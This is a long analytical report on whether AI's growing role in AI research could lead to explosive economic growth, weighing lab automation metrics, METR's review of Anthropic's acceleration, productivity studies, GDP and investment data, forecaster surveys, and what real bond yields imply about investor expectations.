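Forethought separates the loops in a similar way. It puts the chance that improvements in chip technology could sustain acceleration by themselves at about 65%, and the chance for the loop in which AI helps to produce more chips at about 80%, compared with 50% for software. But each cycle of the hardware loops probably takes longer, since a lab can change its code in a day and a chip factory takes years to build. The chip production loop may therefore be the slowest to affect growth, even though it has the best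 chance of sustaining acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the gain since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, is about 9% per point. At that rate, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the four times that the condition requires.

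This suggests that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but the comparison is fragile. The 9% is based on AI engineers' own reports of how much the tools help them. Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising, and they describe both the data and the model as very uncertain. Their paper is also not a fully independent check on the others, since Whitfill, Wu and Halperin co-wrote it.

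### From better AI software to a larger world economy

Arguments about AI research often merge two claims, that AI software will improve extremely fast and that GWP will grow extremely fast. The term "intelligence explosion" adds to the confusion. Cunningham and colleagues use it for AI abilities that reach infinity in finite time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses it for years of AI advances compressed into months or less, and concludes from preliminary evidence that automation could cause one. Neither definition says anything about GWP. For fast progress in software to become explosive economic growth, several more things have to happen:

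1. AI systems become better at a wide range of work as well as at AI research.
2. They speed up research in other fields, including those that need laboratories.
3. Firms turn the results into products, factories and robots.
4. Machines take over most of the work of producing goods and services.

The loop in AI research could run without even the first of these. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, from the broad abilities that other industries need. An AI system can test a faster algorithm within hours and get a clear score. Feedback in much other work is slower and less certain, so systems could improve rapidly on AI research benchmarks while improving little at running a hospital or a building site.

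*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for the second and third steps. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount humans can do. Once the two amounts are similar, total research effort would therefore start to grow much faster. The paper predicts that this would bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and that industry would then expand rapidly.

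Bloom's estimate for the whole economy, an r of 0.32, allows a rough check of the claim. Suppose AI raises research effort a thousandfold overnight and keeps it there, starting from TFP growth of 1.4% a year. In ten years, TFP would rise about sevenfold if λ is 1 and nearly fourfold if λ is 0.5. A century of growth at 1.4% also multiplies TFP by about four. The claim is compatible with sharply falling yields, provided that AI labour can raise research effort a thousandfold. Growth would slow after the initial jump because r is well below 1.

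AI labour would add much less to research effort if research also needs laboratories, trials and equipment that AI can't quickly multiply. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and these other inputs, and equal weights, unlimited AI labour would only double research effort. TFP would then rise by about 22% in ten years, compared with 12% if research effort stayed at its original level. No one has measured this elasticity for research as a whole, and it is probably very different in mathematics, where most of the work is thinking, than in medicine.

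Firms' incentives could also change what they research. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, but it also helps competitors replace each new product sooner. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms may switch to safer, smaller improvements. In some simulations, knowledge grows more slowly as a result, even though innovations arrive more often.

The fourth step probably matters most for GWP. In a review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would dramatically raise growth across a wide range of models. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. This agrees with Davidson's result that automating research alone causes lasting acceleration only if r for the whole economy is above 1, which is about three times Bloom's estimate.

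Even an unlimited supply of AI labour would have a limited effect on growth if it could work only at a computer. In Jones and Tonetti's framework, the gains from automating computer work, spread over ten years, come to about 2% to 6% of extra growth a year, depending on whether displaced workers move to other jobs. Growth of 30% a year would also require machines that do physical work and enough factories to build them.

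## What AI has done so far to research, firms and national output

If AI is going to make growth explosive, its effects should appear first in the companies that build it, then in firms that use it, and last in national output. By late 2026, AI developers were reporting large changes in their own research, while national statistics looked much as they had before.

### How much AI research AI does

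Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes an index of Claude's part in the company's research and development. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and collaborated on or led more than 90%. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

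Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its work records and internal messages from July, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic therefore used its own product to measure itself, and the result would be inflated if that product rated AI too generously. The index can also jump when a modest improvement moves many tasks from just below AL4 to just above it.

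The share of work automated also doesn't directly measure the gain in speed. If Claude did 26% of the work with no human help, and the people it freed moved to the remaining 74%, the company would work about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true gain could be smaller, because people still supervise those tasks, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the others. Epoch AI, which devised the scale, has listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one. The ratings give outsiders a common measure, though they are still the judgements of Epoch's staff.

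In June, Anthropic had reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. As Tom's Hardware points out, Anthropic admits that lines of code are a poor measure of output and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain. Anthropic also tested how much each new model could speed up training code. A model from May 2025 made the code roughly three times as fast, and one from April 2026 made it 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

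Anthropic also compared models with people at choosing the next step in a research project, and the models' choices were better 64% of the time. But the company had picked the 129 cases because the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so the result doesn't show that models have better research judgement in general.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, drew a less impressive conclusion from OpenAI's own data. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time. He puts the length of task that they completed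 unaided 80% of the time at about 15 minutes. On METR's coding tests, an Anthropic model had managed three hours at the same success rate. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models.)

OpenAI's figure also stayed at about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, while the models improved. Naam sees this as a sign that real research is much harder than the tests. But staff may have given the models harder tasks as their trust in them grew, which would hide an improvement. Staff may also have stepped in to save time when a model would eventually have succeeded. The data are good evidence that AI research still needs frequent human attention, but weaker evidence that the models have not improved at it.

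Kirgis and colleagues reported a more direct test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases, judged by people who had written rival papers, can't establish how often such agents fail. But the result fits the companies' own figures, in which AI does far better at carrying out research than at producing finished research that experts accept.

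### Whether AI research has become faster

METR's researchers spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI ability that Cunningham and his co-authors also use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR judged overall that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed.

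METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose by 90% and AI caused 80% of that rise, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is compatible with Anthropic's earlier finding that AI had not caused a sustained twofold acceleration, although METR's range allows for a larger effect.

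Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and whose earlier forecasts Davidson drew on, goes further. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The acceleration is much clearer when the data include unreleased models. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR reached 1.9 by adding newer models that only Anthropic's staff could use. The data from public models alone could be read as a single jump in early 2026, with progress otherwise at its old pace. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look exceptional. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI tends to improve fastest on these.

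Readers can check very little of this themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and Infobae says it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

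METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Both are reasons to take the finding seriously, and it is stronger evidence than a company's own announcement, but weaker than a result other researchers could reproduce.

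The employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company. If each researcher prepares 12 times as many experiments but the chips can run only twice as many, the company learns at most twice as fast.

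The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* on the economics blog noahpinion. A company can double its pace for a while by spending much more, but it needs rapidly growing revenue or patient investors to keep doing so.

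### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A one-off doubling of speed is different from self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as AI progress that keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but compute was still growing, so the finding doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

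The main loop in their model is the one from the previous section, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Their threshold for it, 15% more research productivity for each point on the index, comes from three steps:

1. The compute needed for a given result has fallen by about two-thirds each year, so algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Research staff and computing power for experiments have each grown about threefold a year as well. A given percentage increase in research effort has therefore brought about the same percentage increase in efficiency, so the returns to research are about 1.
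2. When efficiency triples, AI gains about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points have to triple research effort in turn. That works out at roughly 15% more research effort for each point.

They estimate the actual gain per point by comparing two dates. When Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain, and the index had risen by 16 points. That works out to about 9% a point, compounded, so they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration.

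They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2% to 4% a point, and the loop would have to be roughly four to seven times as strong to sustain itself. Naam estimates that it would have to be five to ten times as strong.

The first step of the calculation could also be wrong in the other direction. Published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold to tenfold, and the threshold changes a lot across that range. In the table, research effort always grows threefold a year.

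| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9%, and the same evidence implies that the loop already sustains itself. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing that much faster but progress is not, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

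The gain per point is probably rising too, because early language models did not help researchers and recent ones clearly do. In October, Anthropic's employees reported a 12-fold productivity gain, double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. If that doubling were accurate and the newer model scored less than about five points higher, the gain per point would pass the 15% threshold. The polls are not reliable enough to take literally, but they show why an average over two years could miss a recent change. The calculation supports "probably not yet" much better than any statement about 2027.

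Even a loop that passes the threshold could soon fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of "growth spurt". In the first, AI speeds up only some parts of the work. If training a model has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of compute, eliminating the compute for one only halves the total. In the second, a method is already close to its limit. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. AI is likely to help most with the improvements that are easiest to test, so the recent acceleration at Anthropic could be such a spurt. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this view, which had changed several times during the study.

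The calculation also leaves out the loop in which revenue from AI pays for more chips and data, so it may understate the total feedback. This loop can work inside a single company long before AI visibly affects national output. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still provide much of what they spend. The loop works only as fast as companies can build data centres, however, and local opposition has slowed some of that building. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

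Much of the disagreement about what comes next concerns whether AI research is like mathematics. Naam expects AI to far surpass people in fields where a computer can check every answer, such as formal proofs and parts of programming, but doubts that this will carry over to everything else. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research is surprisingly similar to the mathematics AI already does well, because much of it rewards persistence in trying many fairly easy improvements. Kirgis's two rejected papers support Naam's view, while the 52-fold gain in the training-code test supports Patel's. A computer can score training code more easily than a paper, so both may be right about different parts of AI research.

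### More code, fewer extra products

Outside AI laboratories, AI has had its clearest effect on programming. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that they submitted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, at 2.09 times their baseline rate. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but raised releases, the finished versions that users can install, by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

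A gap this large can arise because writing code is only part of the work of producing a release. Suppose that it takes 36% of the time, and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changes. The time per release falls by 23%, so the same team can produce 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time at all, the team could produce only 56% more. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and economists apply the same reasoning to bottleneck tasks. Nobody measured the 36% directly; it is the share that would reconcile the two results. Some of the extra code may also have been of little use, in which case the real speed-up was smaller than 2.8 times.

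Anthropic has run into the same limit. Human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AI could take over much of the review too, and output would then rise until testing, design or a shortage of customers became the limit. Growth depends more on how long each bottleneck lasts than on the fact that one exists today.

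In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Over the next three, they expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and output by 0.8%. The productivity gain works out to a little under 0.5% a year, about four times the yearly gain in Acemoglu's estimate but far too small to make growth explosive. The survey is good evidence against large effects so far, but executives may not notice gains of 1% or 2% among everything else that affects a firm, and most of the past three years came before capable coding agents. The executives' expectations are weak evidence about the effects of AI that could do whole jobs.

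### National output and the investment boom

Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (July 2026) describes American productivity growth as "decently robust" but not amazing. Employment has not changed much. The American economy grew by roughly 2% in 2025, close to its average for this century, and world output is still growing by about 3% a year.

AI's clearest effect on GDP so far has come from investment in building it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4% of GDP. His calculation does not show that the economy would have stopped growing without AI. These categories include a great deal of ordinary computing. Many of the chips were also imported, and GDP subtracts imports because other countries produced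 them. Without the AI boom, some of the money, workers and electricity would have gone to other uses.

Investment has grown a great deal since then. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025. The $315 billion increase is about 1% of American GDP. The increase could directly add close to that much, at most, to American growth in 2026, because the companies also build abroad and import much of their equipment. The actual contribution is probably well under one percentage point.

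A data centre adds to GDP in the year that firms build it, even if customers rarely use it. Construction can therefore raise growth only while spending on it keeps rising. Explosive growth would require AI to raise output in the rest of the economy. So far, that effect is too small to distinguish from other influences on productivity.

The software figures suggest why. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so 30% more releases would add about 0.6% to GDP if each extra release were worth as much as the existing ones. Over two years, that is 0.3% a year. The actual gain is probably smaller, because downloads did not rise to match the releases.

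Some benefits of AI don't appear in GDP. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers imply that the tools are worth substantially more to users than AI companies earn from them. But GDP has always left out benefits of this kind, including those of free search engines and maps, so this omission can't explain why measured growth has not accelerated as the models predict.

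### What would show first

If growth were starting to accelerate, GDP would be one of the last measures to reflect it. AI companies' revenue and orders for chips and power equipment would rise earlier. They already have, but they would also rise at the start of a boom that ends in disappointment. Falling prices and rapidly growing output in services that AI can supply, such as software, legal work and accounting, would be stronger evidence. Productivity in those industries would rise next. Computers' share of national income, which Jones and Tonetti found falling, would also start to rise.

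Productivity in the whole economy is a poor early signal of AI's effects because it varies so much from year to year. If yearly growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points, it would take about nine years to be reasonably sure that the average had risen by one point, but only one year to notice a rise of five points. Two years of productivity figures, whether good or ordinary, therefore can't show whether AI has begun to help. Growth of 10% a year, let alone 30%, would be obvious.

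The figures for 2025 and 2026 show that explosive growth has not begun, and that AI that can write most of a company's code and prove new theorems is not enough to cause it within a year or so of its arrival. They are also evidence against the highest model projections, such as the 23% growth for 2027 in *GATE*'s default version.

These figures are much weaker evidence about the 2030s. A small sector that grows fast can stay hidden in national statistics for years. If AI's contribution to output were 0.1% of GDP and tripled every year, it would add 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second, 1.8 in the third and 5.4 in the fourth. The tripling might not continue, and most sectors slow down long before they reach that size. But someone looking only at GDP in the first two years could not tell whether AI's contribution would keep tripling or level off.

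How much the lack of clear signs in GDP should change a forecast of explosive growth depends on how likely those signs were to appear by now. Suppose they had a 30% chance of appearing by now if explosive growth were coming by 2040, and only a 5% chance otherwise. Their absence then lowers the odds of explosive growth by 2040 by about a quarter, from even odds to roughly 3 to 4. A forecaster who was nearly certain that explosive growth by 2040 would show signs this early would have to revise much more.

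Data from inside AI laboratories could narrow this uncertainty sooner than GDP data can. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance, and that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Cunningham and colleagues most want companies to report how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending divides between staff, data and different uses of chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With these figures, outsiders could recalculate the 15% threshold every few months and see whether the loop was approaching it.

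## What economists, forecasters and financial markets expect

To estimate what growth might be in the 2030s, some researchers have surveyed economists and forecasters. Others have tried to infer investors' expectations from the interest rates on long-term government bonds.

### A survey that did not mention AI

*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, *PNAS*, 2018) surveyed a panel of growth experts on how fast world income per person would rise between 2010 and 2100. Their combined forecast was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Growth one standard deviation below the central figure would raise income per person about 2.4-fold over the 90 years, while growth one standard deviation above it would raise income 17-fold. The survey was meant to improve studies of climate damage, which had assumed much less uncertainty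 about growth.

Explosive growth is far outside that range. Davidson reports that every expert thought it 90% likely that growth would average less than 5% a year. Taken literally, those answers would allow a 9% chance of explosive growth, but they closely fit bell curves that put the chance well below 1%.

He gives three reasons not to rely heavily on the survey. The experts did not specialise in forecasts this long, and rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. The survey included growth data for 1900 to 2000 and a warm-up question about recent American growth, but nothing about AI or the acceleration of growth in earlier centuries. It also had no questions about outcomes the experts considered less than 10% likely.

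The survey also asked for a 90-year average, which can hide a late burst of growth, as it can in Müller and colleagues' statistical model. Even a confident forecast of less than 5% therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth in the 2090s. The survey's central figure is almost the same as the model's, probably because both rely on twentieth-century growth. The survey is good evidence of what economists expected when they weren't asked about AI.

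### Forecasts with and without rapid AI progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average to complete and covered only the American economy.

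Respondents considered three scenarios for AI's abilities by 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, cuts years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and superforecasters gave it 13%.

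The table shows median forecasts of yearly GDP growth for 2045–2049, and the chance that growth in those years averages more than 10%.

| Group | Growth, overall forecast | Growth, if AI progress is rapid | Chance of growth above 10%, overall | Chance of growth above 10%, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
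| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

Even the overall forecasts are high by official standards. The economists expect American growth of 2.5% in the late 2040s, compared with 1.3% and 1.6% in two standard long-range projections. But no group's median is near Davidson's threshold of 30%, and every group considers growth above 10% very unlikely.

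The figures for growth above 10% are less reliable than the medians because no respondent directly gave a probability of very fast growth. Respondents gave low, middle and high estimates, and the researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of three. A respondent who expected either 3% growth or explosive growth could not have expressed that view properly, so this survey partly shares the third weakness that Davidson found in the 2018 survey.

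The groups have similar growth forecasts for the near future. For 2025–2029, their overall forecasts are all 2.4% or 2.5% a year, and their forecasts assuming rapid AI progress range from 3.3% to 3.7%. They disagree more about the long-run effects of very capable AI. Economists expect 3.5% annual growth in that case, which would double the economy every 20 years, while AI specialists expect 5.3%, which would double it every 13 years. Superforecasters are the most doubtful that rapid AI progress will happen, but they expect somewhat more growth from it than economists do.

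Views differ more within each group than between groups. Karger and colleagues found that the economists' disagreement came more from their views on AI's economic effects than from their views on AI progress. Earlier, O'Neill and colleagues traced most of the gap between published forecasts to whether the forecaster expected AGI. The two findings are compatible because published models with full automation mostly assume that firms will use the machines, which many of the surveyed economists doubt.

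The economists' most common reason for expecting a small effect was slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption explains a small effect by 2029 well, but it is less convincing for the late 2040s, 15 to 20 years after AI in the rapid scenario has matched people on cost and reliability. Over that time, the economists' forecast rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%. Defending that forecast requires lasting bottlenecks of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe, or regulation that holds for decades.

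The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary refers to "69 leading economists", but only two of them came from the group the researchers had selected for being well known. Respondents were younger and more often European than those invited, and had published less in the top journals. Adjusting for experience and location changed the results little, but it can't correct for any unusual interest in AI among respondents.

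*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists similar weaknesses in expert surveys on AI generally. Enthusiasts may be more likely to answer, small changes in wording produce very different results, and nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. Superforecasters earned their track record on geopolitical questions that were settled much sooner. The survey's answers are also somewhat old, because it closed before the sharp rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads.

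### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their expectations may be more carefully considered than answers to a survey. Economists try to infer them from the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. The usual starting point is the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth rate of consumption, and ρ measures impatience. The term θ is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. It is unrelated to the θ used for land's share in Kremer's model.

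Someone who lends a dollar for a year gives up consumption now for more of it later. A dollar received next year is worth about ρ less to the lender because of the wait, and about θg less because the lender will be richer by then. Lending is worthwhile only if the interest makes up for both. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%.

Expecting a catastrophe has the same effect, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to use their savings. If m is the annual probability of human extinction, the rule becomes r = ρ + m + θg.

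But no investor is certain of either outcome, and a modest chance of 30% growth would leave long-term rates far below 31%. With the values above and steady growth of 2%, a bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in 30 years is worth 41 cents today. If growth will be 2% for 20 years and 30% for the last ten, the bond is worth less than 4 cents, because its owner will be so much richer that an extra dollar will matter little. An investor who gives the second outcome a 20% chance values the bond at about 33 cents (0.8 × 41 + 0.2 × 4), which is a yield of 3.7%.

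| Investors' belief about the next 30 years | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| Growth stays at 2% | 3.0% |
| 20% chance of ten explosive years at the end | 3.7% |
| 20% chance of human extinction | 3.7% |
| 50% chance of ten explosive years at the end | 5.0% |
| Certainty of ten explosive years at the end | 11.1% |

Bond yields could show that investors confidently expected explosive growth, but a belief that it had a 20% chance would be hard to detect. Yields also can't show whether investors expect explosive growth or extinction, because a 20% chance of either raises yields by almost the same amount.

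### What the level of real yields can exclude

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. They pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. Their paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) develops the case that extinction risk and growth would both show up in asset prices.

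The United States sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, known as TIPS, and their yields directly measure real interest rates. The 30-year yield was below zero at the end of 2021, about 1.5% at the start of 2023 and about 2.5% in late 2025. These yields are too low for investors to be nearly certain of explosive growth by the 2050s, but investors could still give it a 10% or 20% chance, because nobody knows ρ and θ well enough to say whether the yield without AI would have been 2.5% or 1.8%. Davidson's estimate of about 30% is also for the whole period to 2100, and a 30-year bond covers less than half of that.

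The rise in yields since 2021 is equally hard to interpret. Much of it came in 2022, when central banks were raising interest rates to fight inflation, and the change was larger than a 20% chance of explosive growth would cause. Government borrowing, ageing populations and foreign demand for safe assets also move yields.

The evidence for the rule is mixed. Earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or different measures of inflation, found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real interest rates. A newer version of Chow's paper finds a positive relationship across countries when it uses medium-term rates, according to a literature review in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026).

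Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on what people will be able to buy. If growth means more of today's goods, an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. But if it brings new goods, such as a treatment that adds decades to life, people might save more to afford them. In the Ramsey rule, θ would then be small, and even fast growth would barely raise interest rates.

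Investors could also be wrong, though a large error is less likely because anyone who recognized it could profit. An investor could bet against long-term bonds and gain as soon as others came to expect faster growth, even before explosive growth began. If the 30-year real yield rises by one percentage point, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses about a quarter of its value. But the bet could lose money for years before expectations changed, and few investors can hold a losing position that long.

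### Yields around the release of new models

Andrews and Farboodi looked at American bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model, to separate news about AI from everything else that moves interest rates. The simple theory predicts that yields would rise if investors took these releases as signs of faster growth or greater danger.

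Long-term yields fell instead, some by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average. The drop started two to three weeks before the release, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks afterwards. The early start is not necessarily suspicious, since outside testers often see models before the public does.

To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Changes this extreme had about a 4% probability over a window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, allowing for the number of different bonds tested. The probability was 13% over a window twice as long, so the effect is clearer over the shorter window.

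The declines were concentrated around releases that looked like good news for AI progress, judging by forecasts on the website Metaculus of when general AI would arrive. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where the median forecast date moved earlier, and showed no significant change around the 13 where it moved later. Yields still fell after removing any one, two or three of the 17 releases, and within each of the three periods studied, though the declines in some of these smaller samples were not statistically significant.

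Share prices fit less well, because neither the broad American stock market nor the shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, moved unusually around the releases. Nvidia's shares are an obvious place to look for a response to important AI news, but their price swings so much in ordinary weeks that a moderate response could go unnoticed.

In the simplest economic model, with θ at 2, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome means extinction, or abundance so great that money stops mattering. The second figure is twice the first because the Ramsey rule multiplies growth by θ.

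Neither explanation is believable as it stands. If the effects of all 30 releases add up, the growth explanation implies that investors cut their forecast of long-run growth by about 1.5 percentage points in three years, most of the 2% a year that rich countries are used to. Yet the economists whom Karger surveyed expected AI to raise growth. A lower chance of extinction or abundance can't be the whole explanation either. Both outcomes would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in their probability shouldn't change the bonds' relative price. But long-term ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-protected ones around the releases.

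### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The Ramsey rule leaves out uncertainty. People who are less sure of their future income save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. A common extension of the rule subtracts ½θ²σ² from the interest rate, where σ is the typical yearly swing in consumption growth. With θ at 2, an increase in σ from 2% to 10% lowers the rate by 1.9 points, which almost cancels the effect of one extra point of expected growth. The investment firm PIMCO thinks AI may lower interest rates over the next several years for this reason, even if it raises growth later. But when Andrews and Farboodi separated the possible causes in their simple model, uncertainty played very little part.

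PIMCO also suggests that AI improves expectations for government finances. Faster growth would bring in more tax, which would make government bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. Two of the event study's results count against this as the main reason government bond yields fell, because the price of insurance against an American default mostly did not move unusually around the releases, and corporate bond yields fell too.

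A third explanation is that the gains from AI go to a small number of owners. Wealthy households save a large share of extra income, and more saving lowers interest rates. Workers who fear for their wages may also save more. In the survey, AI specialists expected GDP growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid, but they expected the median household's real income to rise only from about $81,000 in 2023 to $95,000 in 2050, or 0.6% a year. If median-income households set the interest rate, the g in the Ramsey rule is 0.6%, however fast the whole economy grows.

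Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports a result that fits this explanation. Yields fell after releases of closed models, which only their developers can run, but rose after releases of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Open models should spread the gains more widely, but they may also differ in other ways that matter to investors, such as how easily criminals can misuse them.

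But concentrated ownership can also push interest rates up. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), each household's share of future AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. According to Andrews and Farboodi, later work by Maresca describes how good news about AI could instead lower yields by moving wealth away from the households that buy safe bonds. Until economists know which effect is stronger, low or falling yields are only weak evidence against fast growth.

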